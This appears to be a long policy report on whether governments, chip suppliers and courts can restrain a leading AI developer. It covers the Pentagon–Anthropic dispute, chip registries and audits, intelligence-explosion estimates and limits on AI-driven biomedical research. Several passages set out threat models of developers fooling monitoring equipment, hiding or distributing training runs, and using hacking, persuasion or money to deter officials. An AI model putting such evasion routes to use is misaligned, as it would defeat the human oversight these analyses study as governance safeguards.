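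Hegseth went further and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon and computing power to Anthropic. If the courts had let the ban stand and the Pentagon had enforced it in full, those companies would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. A procurement dispute could thus have cut off much of Anthropic's computing power.

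The courts have divided over Hegseth's measures. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down a designation he had made under one law and blocked both the ban on contractors and a government-wide ban ordered by President Trump. Fortune (2026) quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that in September a federal appeals court upheld, by two votes to one, a designation Hegseth had made under a second law. Anthropic asked for further review in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

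| | Supply-chain-risk designation, March | Export order, June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the government wanted | Military use of Claude without Anthropic's two limits | Stronger safeguards and early access to new models |
| What Anthropic lost | Military contracts and, it says, billions of dollars in business | All sales of its two best models |
| How Anthropic responded | Refused and sued | Complied at once and negotiated |
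| Result | Courts divided, with the limits still in place in September | Controls lifted after 18 days |

Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, two months after the designation. Giving way would also have been a greater sacrifice than it was in June, because Anthropic considered AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons and thought domestic surveillance violated basic rights. Legal power over a developer therefore depends, like power over its supplies, on how much the developer would lose by refusing compared with complying.

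### Why enforcement may still need hardware

Anthropic could not have disobeyed the June order in secret, because it was offering Fable to hundreds of millions of people. It could more easily have hidden what happened inside its data centres. A developer that uses AI to build better AI can go months without releasing anything, so a government that wants to limit this work needs a way to see it.

Large clusters of chips give governments a physical chokepoint. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that advanced AI is suited to regulation because it needs huge, expensive and visible infrastructure. He calculates that the largest training run of 2030 could use 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. Few companies could afford it. The AI chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear supply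 chain. Each item under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

A government would begin by finding the clusters from satellite images, electricity use and chip sales. It would count the chips, ideally with a registry that gave each one a unique number, and compare the total with manufacturers' records. Then it would check how developers were using them. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. If officials found an unauthorised run, they could order the data centre to stop it or have the power disconnected.

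Governments can uncover a good deal through ordinary law, without physical chokepoints. Investigators can demand documents and question staff under oath, and a company that trains large models has many employees who might report wrongdoing. But these sources become less reliable as AI takes over the research, because fewer people need to know what a project involves.

Hardware matters even more between countries. American and Chinese officials have little reason to trust each other's laws against dangerous training runs. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that states will accept long-lasting limits only if they can verify that their rivals are complying. If neither side trusted the monitoring equipment, each could turn off its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. That would be reliable, but nobody could use the chips for other purposes either.

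### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favours an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Barnett wants to keep open the option of an arrangement that would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing. States would gather all sizeable clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make the limit easier to evade. People could keep using existing models.

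Several developments could make such an arrangement unworkable, and Barnett rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Development | Why it weakens control | How hard to reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips spread to many small or hidden sites | Officials can't find or count them | Difficult |
| Developers learn to fool monitoring equipment | A forbidden training run looks like permitted work | Reversible |
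| Developers train one model across many small clusters | No single site is large enough to attract attention | Difficult |
| Better algorithms reduce the computing needed | Dangerous models fall below the limit | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Restrictions become costly and unpopular | Difficult |
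| AI companies gain political influence | They lobby against restrictions | Reversible |

Estimates suggest that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. A developer could train an equally capable one on 100 of the same chips after a little over six years at the slow rate, or after about 20 months at the fast rate. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring smaller clusters, until they were trying to track equipment that any small company could own.

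Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which just fits in the memory of four Nvidia B300 chips. If thieves copied a dangerous model, or a developer published it, controlling large data centres would no longer prevent its use. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model.

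The argument is stronger for misuse than for domination by one company. A terrorist might need only one copy of a dangerous model, but a developer that wanted millions of copies doing research, running businesses or directing weapons would still need an enormous number of chips, which would be easy to find. Falling training costs also make older capabilities cheap, but not the most advanced model, because the leader can spend the savings on a larger or better one. Governments may therefore lose the ability to stop small groups from using dangerous AI well before they lose the ability to detect the leading developer's data centres.

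Smaller clusters could still give a leader somewhere to hide part of its work. Barnett recommends that governments require new chips to prove their location in order to function, encourage small buyers to rent computing instead of owning chips, and keep the supply chain concentrated. The last recommendation conflicts with the aims of many governments, which subsidise new chip factories to make their own supply safer. Each new producer makes it harder to track chips and easier to defy the existing producers.

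Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model would be the first that nobody could contain. That uncertainty is a reason to build a registry early, since a registry imposes little burden and does not require anyone to stop training. It is a weaker reason to impose the research restrictions, which would be a much greater burden if the danger turned out to be distant.

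### Denying chips to those without oversight

Belfield would make access to chips a reward for accepting regulation. Within a country, a developer would need to submit to oversight before it could build up a large stock of advanced chips. It would have to notify the government of major training runs, meet security standards and accept audits of its data centres. Later, it might need permission before starting a run or releasing a model.

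Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement between countries, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new international agency would certify each state's regulation of advanced AI. States without certification could not import the most advanced chips. Members would begin with a chip registry, then add random audits and records of each chip's owners.

The proposal avoids one weakness of the American chip controls on China, which offered Chinese developers nothing in return for safer conduct. Under Belfield's agreement, an excluded state could regain access by regulating its developers. It could also build its own supply chain, as China did, so the threat would work best on countries that can't afford to build one. Belfield expects the system to take years or decades to build, and acknowledges that better algorithms or distributed training would greatly weaken the case for it if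 they removed the need for huge clusters.

The international part would also do little about the leading developers of 2026, because most of them are American. The United States would be one of the agreement's main enforcers, and it is hard to imagine the Netherlands or Taiwan refusing chips or machines to American companies because the United States had failed an inspection. The domestic part would matter more, but a developer denied new chips could still use the ones it had. Belfield's requirements to get permission for training and release would therefore take effect sooner than the ban on new chips.

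### What only a home government can do

A supplier can only refuse to provide its own product, and a foreign government can mainly withhold inputs or close its own market. The developer's home government can order the company to stop an activity even if it already has the chips and electricity to continue. In June that took less than a day, whereas a refusal by TSMC would take about four months to reduce chip deliveries.

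The home government can also order every cloud provider to cut off a developer, whereas the providers would face legal risk if they agreed among themselves to do so. It can send inspectors into data centres and punish executives who lie to them, which no chip seller can do. It can lift the restrictions just as quickly once the developer complies, as Lutnick did. A promise to restore supply makes a threat more effective because the developer gains something by complying.

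Foreign governments had no comparable power over the June order. Axios reported that the loss of both models set back the cyber capabilities of American allies around the world. Those allies could not order Anthropic to restore access, and withholding chips from the United States would not have made up the loss. If they had wanted Anthropic to withdraw a model that Washington supported, they could have banned the model at home, but Anthropic could have kept developing it in California.

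Legal power has limits that a physical cutoff lacks. A developer can challenge an order in court, and Lin's ruling shows that it can win. A judge might suspend an order during a dangerous training run while the two sides argue over an export law that Congress wrote for other purposes. Anthropic itself said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. A clear statute would make a future order harder to overturn and harder to misuse.

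### When the state takes the developer's side

A government that wants its leading developer to win can use all these powers just as well. It can keep chips from foreign rivals, as the United States has done with China, and defend the developer's power supply against local objections, as it did for xAI in Mississippi. Whether physical chokepoints restrain a developer therefore depends on what the government that controls them wants.

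American policy in late 2026 leaned toward helping AI developers. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump that promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also supported a rapid expansion of data centres that day despite community concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

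The White House has since made the accord more specific. Reuters reported in December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors can reveal problems, but a voluntary accord gives the government no new power to stop a developer that ignores their findings.

Amodei has asked for much stronger rules than these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

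Sacks has a point about the waiting period. If every developer had to wait equally long, the leader would keep its lead, and newcomers might find the testing harder to afford. But a power to block training could hurt the leader most, since the leader would probably be the first to train a model that worried the government. The proposal is also evidence against a simple alliance between the state and the developers, because in November the head of a leading developer wanted the government to have more control over his company than a prominent adviser to the president would support.

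The Pentagon dispute points to a different danger, that a government may restrain a developer for its own reasons. Hegseth used his power to demand fewer limits on military AI. If the government had completely controlled Anthropic's chips, it could have made the same demand much more forcefully, and Anthropic might not have been able to refuse. Chokepoints intended as a defence against concentrated power could therefore concentrate it in the state.

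A government's willingness to confront a developer also depends on whether it has alternatives. The Pentagon could exclude Claude partly because other companies offered advanced models, though few were good enough for national-security work. If one developer pulled far ahead, the government could not get AI of the same quality elsewhere. The appeals court was already worried about this dependence in September, when it upheld the exclusion of Claude partly because a model might shut down during a military operation.

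Competition with China pushes the government in the same direction. Barnett argues that a state risks falling behind if it slows its own developers without a similar commitment from its rivals, so its leaders will want to verify that commitment first. Until then, they can treat almost any restriction on the leading American developer as helping China.

If the US government and a leading developer did work closely together, foreign suppliers would struggle to stop them. The Dutch had little success against Washington even with ASML's monopoly. China has more leverage through rare earths, but it would probably use it to get chips or lower tariffs rather than to make AI safer for everyone. American courts could still intervene, but perhaps too late to change much, as with xAI's turbines.

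## How much power can a developer gain without new hardware?

A threat to stop chip deliveries has little force if a software intelligence explosion lets the developer pull far ahead using the chips it already has. Whether this can happen depends mainly on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, and on how much computing power the search takes.

Better software gets more work out of the same chips. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for designing algorithms, had found a way to schedule data-centre jobs that freed 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power. Better training methods bring much larger gains, as shown by the rapid fall in the cost of training an equally capable model.

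### The growth equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, meaning how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing. E is research effort, and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

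Now suppose that AI does all the research and the developer gets no new chips. Research effort then equals the number of chips, C, multiplied by software efficiency, so C × A can replace E:

growth rate of A = θ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Researchers usually combine λ and β into a single number, the returns to research, r = λ/β. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. As the software improves, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Extra chips would make progress faster but would not change r.

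The table compares returns of 1.2 with returns of 0.8. It assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes three months, about as long as it takes to train a new model. With returns of 1.2, β is 0.83 and each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the one before. With returns of 0.8, β is 1.25 and each doubling takes 19 per cent longer.

| | Returns of 1.2 | Returns of 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
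| First doubling | 3 months | 3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.9 months | 6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.1 months | 14 months |
| Time to become 32 times as efficient | 12 months | 22 months |
| Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient | 19 months | 74 months |

With returns of 1.2, software in the equation becomes infinitely efficient after a little over two years. This is impossible because training runs take time and efficiency has physical limits. Forethought estimates, with great uncertainty, that software could become roughly a trillion times as efficient before reaching those limits. With returns of 0.8, progress slows from the start, but software still becomes 32 times as efficient in under two years. A developer could therefore gain a large lead even if its progress never accelerated.

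Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated in March 2025 that automating AI research would most likely compress three years of progress into one, and could compress as many as ten. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* calculates that if software efficiency normally triples each year, three years of progress in one would let a developer go from running 10 million AI workers to running 270 million on the same chips.

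### What the estimates measure

Forethought cites Epoch AI's range of 0.8 to 3.5 for the returns to research in several kinds of software. Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each update improves its play. Epoch AI converted those improvements into equivalent computing time and measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran. For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical software, Epoch AI had only a single average rate of progress for each and measured effort by counting the people who wrote research papers. The middle estimates for all four were above 1, but Epoch AI trusts the chess result more.

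| What the estimate is based on | Middle estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, adjusted for other kinds of progress | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Language models, with effort measured by papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| The cost of running AI, with effort measured by staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The computer vision data measure the computing power needed to train a model, but the equation uses the computing power needed to run AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), whose estimate is in the second row, tried to correct for this difference and for improvements other than efficiency. Across their range of estimates, doubling the research effort could multiply software efficiency by anything from 1.3 to 12.

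The estimate for language models has a different weakness. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counted papers on language processing, but language models also use ideas from other fields. For example, residual connections, which help information pass through a network with many layers, came largely from computer vision. When Ho and Whitfill instead used OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers since late 2022, they estimated returns of about 0.96. That method leaves out research done elsewhere that OpenAI benefited from.

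The last row of the table comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which adds a second condition. AI must become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, and it must also keep learning new ones. If it learns new tasks too slowly, the people doing the remaining tasks slow down the research as a whole. If it learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the developer only spreads the same chips over more work. Progress accelerates only if the returns on both are above 1. Tadepalli's middle estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for new tasks, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of simulations.

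Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion. Forethought's estimate is also about 50 per cent, but the two figures are not independent, since both rely on poor historical measurements of efficiency. Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

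### Can thinking replace experiments?

All these estimates treat research mainly as thinking, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing for the final training of models it released. Most of the rest went on experiments. If AI gave the company a thousand times as many researchers but no new chips, most of them would be waiting for computing power to run their experiments.

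Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If X is computing for experiments and L is thinking, research effort is

E = [a × X^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

and a is the weight on experiments. An elasticity above 1 means that enough thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. Below 1, progress soon depends almost entirely on whichever input is scarcer. The table gives experiments a weight of two-thirds and shows what happens when thinking increases a thousandfold on a fixed amount of computing.

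| Elasticity | Increase in research effort |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 126-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to find out using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model implied that thinking can replace computing, but a second model, which allowed for the growing size of the leading models, implied that it can't. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the research, also calls the evidence mixed.

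Ho and Whitfill consider the middle row, where the elasticity is 1. In that case, only about a third of any increase in thinking counts as an increase in research effort, so they divide their estimates of returns by three, which puts them all below 1. Even the favourable estimates would then not produce a sustained acceleration, so the objection matters more than the disagreement over returns.

One reply is that experiments may not have to keep growing. Developers have needed ever larger experiments partly because each new generation of models used more chips. If the number of chips is fixed, the largest possible training run stops growing, so the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic result may not hold. More efficient training should also reduce the compute that many experiments need.

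But experiments that use little compute can mislead researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training methods have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. A researcher who tested new methods only on small models would probably miss some of the best methods. Epoch AI also points out that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas.

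A stronger reply is that AI could learn more from each experiment. It could predict some results without running the test, stop failing tests sooner and choose more informative ones.

### How well AI chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability directly. It gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or improving a model's resistance to hostile prompts. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code. Each attempt could use a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per problem, and the best expert attempt on each problem served as the standard.

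Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a given score, the model would typically need about 17. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is above the expert's level. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert.

If the result carried over to a leading developer's own research, replacing its experts with the model would be like having 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments. A developer whose hardware doubled every year would need about 14 months to gain as much from new hardware. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, much faster than the world's stock of AI hardware has grown.

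The benefit is likely to be smaller in practice. The models could check their progress against a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert standard. The experts had been able to see their scores, which put the model at a disadvantage, and with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. The experiments were also far smaller than those at a leading developer, which may use thousands of chips at once.

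The models have improved mainly at reaching good results sooner. Their final scores, not adjusted for how much computing they used, have doubled only about every 15 months. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this variation.

Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI to classify 540 of the models' final solutions by originality, and it found none with a wholly new component. The experts' solutions contained none either, so this is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The result may have more to do with the limits on what anyone can invent in 40 hours of computing on one chip.

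TasteVal also gave everyone the problem to solve, whereas a research leader has to decide which problems are worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for agreement among the researchers. The test used only 92 pairs of proposals and an older model than Opus 5.5, and it treated the researchers' preferences as correct.

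TasteVal offers some direct evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between tests, it used its experimental computing power about 1.4 times as efficiently, although the result was not statistically significant. Extra thinking also uses chips, so the developer would have to take some from other work.

Evidence from whole companies suggests that AI does not yet speed up AI research enough for progress to accelerate without new inputs. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that such acceleration would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability, to increase research productivity by 15 per cent. They put the actual increase since the launch of coding agents at about 9 per cent. They call the calculation rough, as it relies partly on what engineers said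 about their own productivity, and they think the 9 per cent figure is rising. A sustained acceleration on existing chips therefore looks possible within the next few years but is far from certain.

### What better software could deliver on its own

Money is the easiest thing to gain. 80,000 Hours suggests that a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run could earn $20 an hour, or even $200, if it did the work of a skilled office worker. Colossus 2 has the capacity of roughly 1.2 million H100s. At $20 an hour per H100, that capacity would earn about $200 billion a year, though competition and a large supply of AI workers would push the price down.

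So far, however, revenue has grown along with computing power. According to 80,000 Hours, leading AI companies increase their computing power by a factor of three to four each year and their revenue by a factor of four to five. Revenue from each chip has therefore grown much more slowly than total revenue.

Hacking depends even less on physical resources. The top American models are already much better at it than China's Kimi K3. A developer that extended this lead could find flaws in other organisations' systems before anyone else knew of them, then use them to steal designs, spy on officials or disable equipment. In 2018 an ordinary computer virus stopped production at several TSMC factories for up to three days. A developer could do far more damage, but it would be disrupting its own chip supply and would risk being shut down by its government.

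AI can also make mathematical discoveries on existing chips. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science. Most such results bring prestige rather than power. Cryptography is an exception, because a developer that secretly learned to break a common form of encryption could read other people's messages and forge their digital signatures.

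Anthropic came somewhat close to this in November, when it published a new attack, found by an internal Claude model, on some of the mathematics behind encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack did not break the American standards. Using the attack would also require a powerful quantum computer, so an attacker would still need hardware.

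Political influence may depend less on hardware than any of these. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. Additional training for persuasion made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive but also less accurate, and it mattered more than making the models larger. Changing someone's answer after a conversation is much easier than changing the result of an election, but a developer whose assistant advised hundreds of millions of people would have many opportunities to influence voters.

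A developer can also gain influence by becoming hard to do without, which helped xAI win federal support for its turbines. If one company's AI were far better than the rest, officials might even rely on that AI for advice on how to regulate it.

### What still needs factories

A developer could use these powers to become rich, well informed and politically protected, but not to manufacture anything. Its AI might design a better chip, drone or medicine in a day, but someone would still have to make it.

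The value of more thinking would eventually fall as well. 80,000 Hours imagines a world in which everyone has a hundred experts checking every small decision. At that point, another AI worker would earn less than it cost to run, and further growth would require robots. Some fields, such as mathematics, could advance a long way before then, but in others, such as medicine, AI would soon produce more good ideas than laboratories could test.

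Software also gives a developer little protection against physical force. Police can enter its offices, and a government can seize its data centres or order a utility to disconnect them. A developer might use hacking, persuasion or money to discourage officials from acting, but it could not stop soldiers who were willing to follow orders. To match a state's military power, it would need its own weapons and people or machines to use them.

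### How much leverage suppliers would lose

An example shows how a software lead would change the effect of a chip cutoff. A developer and its rivals start with 100 units of hardware each and equally good software. Suppliers then stop selling to the developer, which loses 9 per cent of its chips a year, while the rivals' hardware doubles annually. The rivals' software triples in efficiency each year. The developer has automated its research, so the first doubling of its software's efficiency takes three months, about two and a half times as fast as the rivals' pace.

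The table multiplies hardware by software efficiency. In the row where experiments limit research, the returns would be 1.2 if research depended on thinking alone. But only a third of any increase in thinking counts, so each doubling of software efficiency takes 41 per cent longer than the last.

| | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut-off developer, returns of 1.2 | 2,800 | Over a million, unless other limits stop it |
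| Cut-off developer, returns of 0.8 | 870 | 3,300 |
| Cut-off developer, experiments hold back research | 640 | 1,500 |
| Rivals with normal deliveries | 600 | 3,600 |

With returns of 1.2, the cutoff makes almost no difference. With returns of 0.8, the rivals catch up just before the end of the second year. If experiments hold back research, the rivals catch up soon after the end of the first year. Without any software advantage, the developer would have fallen behind immediately, so in all three cases chip suppliers lose at least a year of leverage, during which the developer could do a great deal.

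The example favours the developer because it assumes that rivals neither automate their own research nor copy its methods. If rivals stayed as close behind as Chinese developers have, they would benefit from many of the same improvements. But copying could become harder if AI did the research inside one company that published nothing.

Suppliers would also struggle to respond in time. Ho and Whitfill warn that developers might concentrate on automating AI research rather than selling new products, so progress could speed up before most people noticed. If TSMC found out and refused new orders, deliveries would take about 16 weeks to fall, and by then the developer's software would have more than doubled in efficiency. Chipmakers would have to act before the lead appeared, when they had the least evidence that they needed to.

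After the lead appeared, a cloud company or the developer's home government could still restrain the developer. A developer that owned its data centres would be vulnerable only to the government and to loss of power. Makers of chips, machines and power equipment would regain some leverage once the developer wanted to expand its hardware or build things in the physical world, but by then it would have far more money, better information and perhaps the government's support.

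## How fast could AI speed up laboratory research and clinical trials?

AI can already design a new protein in a day or two, but testing a medicine in people still takes years. Better AI will probably shorten the design work far more than the trials. Hospitals and drug regulators will therefore keep a good deal of control over medical research, but they have much less control over a leading AI developer, which can become rich and powerful without selling drugs.

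### Thinking, experiment and waiting

The time a physical research project takes is made up of thinking, experiment and waiting. Thinking includes choosing a question, designing a test and interpreting the results. Experiment is the hands-on work of mixing, building and measuring. Some of the waiting is for natural processes, such as cells growing or patients getting better or worse. The rest is for other people, who may take weeks to deliver a chemical or sign a form.

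If these steps follow one another, the gain from speeding them up is

overall speed-up = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + f₃/s₃)

Each f is one activity's share of the original time, and each s is how many times faster that activity becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. If thinking takes 40 per cent of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project becomes only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast.

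Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is an extreme example of how much longer testing can take than design. The company settled the design in two days in January 2020, after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. An AI that designed it in one second would have saved only two days. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) also cites the time needed for physical testing to explain why AI has progressed more slowly in biology than in mathematics, where researchers can often check an idea without a laboratory.

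### A ten-year drug programme

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with four years to find and prepare a candidate and six for trials and review. If AI cuts the four years to 0.4, the whole programme takes 6.4 years, which is about 1.6 times as fast. Even eliminating those four years would make it only about 1.7 times as fast.

Real trials usually take longer than six years. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, calculated the following averages for drugs in trials between 2011 and 2020.

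| Stage | Purpose | Average time | Chance of moving on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase I | Check safety and dose in a small group | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | See whether the drug works in patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Measure benefits and side effects in a large group | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | Regulator decides whether to approve | 1.3 years | 91% |
| Whole process | | 10.5 years | 7.9% |

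Including four years of earlier work, the programme takes 14.5 years. Cutting that earlier work to 0.4 years would make the programme only 1.3 times as fast.

AI could help more by choosing better candidates. At a success rate of 7.9 per cent, companies start trials of about 13 drugs for each one that reaches the market. Suppose a company tests candidates for one disease one after another, and each failure uses up the design time plus four years of trials. If p is the chance that a candidate succeeds and d is the design time, the average number of years until the first approval is

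(1/p − 1) × (d + 4) + d + 6

| | One in four succeeds | One in two succeeds | All succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four years of design | 34 years | 18 years | 10 years |
| 0.4 years of design | 19.6 years | 10.8 years | 6.4 years |

Faster design alone reduces the average from 34 years to just under 20. If AI also doubles the success rate, the company gets its drug in about 11 years, roughly three times as fast as before.

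A rich company, however, can test many candidates at once. If it started with 12, each with an independent one-in-four chance of success, it would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success after ten years. Better candidates would then save it a great deal of money but little time, and faster design would again make the process only 1.6 times as fast. In practice the candidates might all fail for the same reason, such as a mistaken theory of the disease, so better ones would still save some time.

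### The "compressed 21st century"

Amodei made the best-known optimistic forecast in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies. He predicted that such AI would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in this prediction, but he is also a former biologist and gives detailed reasons for it.

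He borrows a question from economics and asks how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. He lists five things that could limit its value: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits that constrain what people can do, and physics. He expects these to limit AI heavily at first, but thinks it would find ways around many of them over time, for instance by inventing a test on cells that replaces one on animals.

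Amodei's case for a tenfold acceleration rests on a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, that he thinks drive more than half of biological progress. Most are tools, such as gene editing or new kinds of microscope. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that talent matters more than luck or the number of experiments. Many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei also thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

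He is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments must follow others and each takes a minimum time. He argues that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work, which requires large studies. He thinks an excellent drug could go through the whole process in about a year.

The forecast depends heavily on that last estimate. If trials and review still took six years, a drug designed in the first year would reach patients in the seventh, and researchers would have almost no time to learn from the results and try again. AI could still start ten times as many drugs at once, but these would all be first attempts, so researchers would not gain a century's worth of learning. With one-year trials, they could go through several rounds in a decade.

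### The sceptics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. People can learn some things only by trying them in the real world, and they have to go slowly where mistakes could kill someone. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that scientists publish far more papers than they did a century ago, but progress has not sped up to match. If a shortage of papers and ideas was never the bottleneck, using AI to produce more of them will not help much.

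Drug-development researchers object more specifically that faster tools did not prevent 60 years of declining research productivity. Jack Scannell and colleagues showed in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Chemists learned to make and screen molecules far faster during the same period. The decline stopped around 2010.

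Scannell and Jim Bosley offered an explanation in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). Companies choose drugs by testing them on cells and animals, and many of these tests predict human results poorly. Screening ten times as many molecules with a poor test mostly finds molecules that do well on the test rather than in people. In their model, raising the correlation between the test and human outcomes by 0.1 could help at least as much as screening ten times as many molecules. Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano similarly calculated in 2021 that fewer failures in trials would be worth more to a company than faster or cheaper early research.

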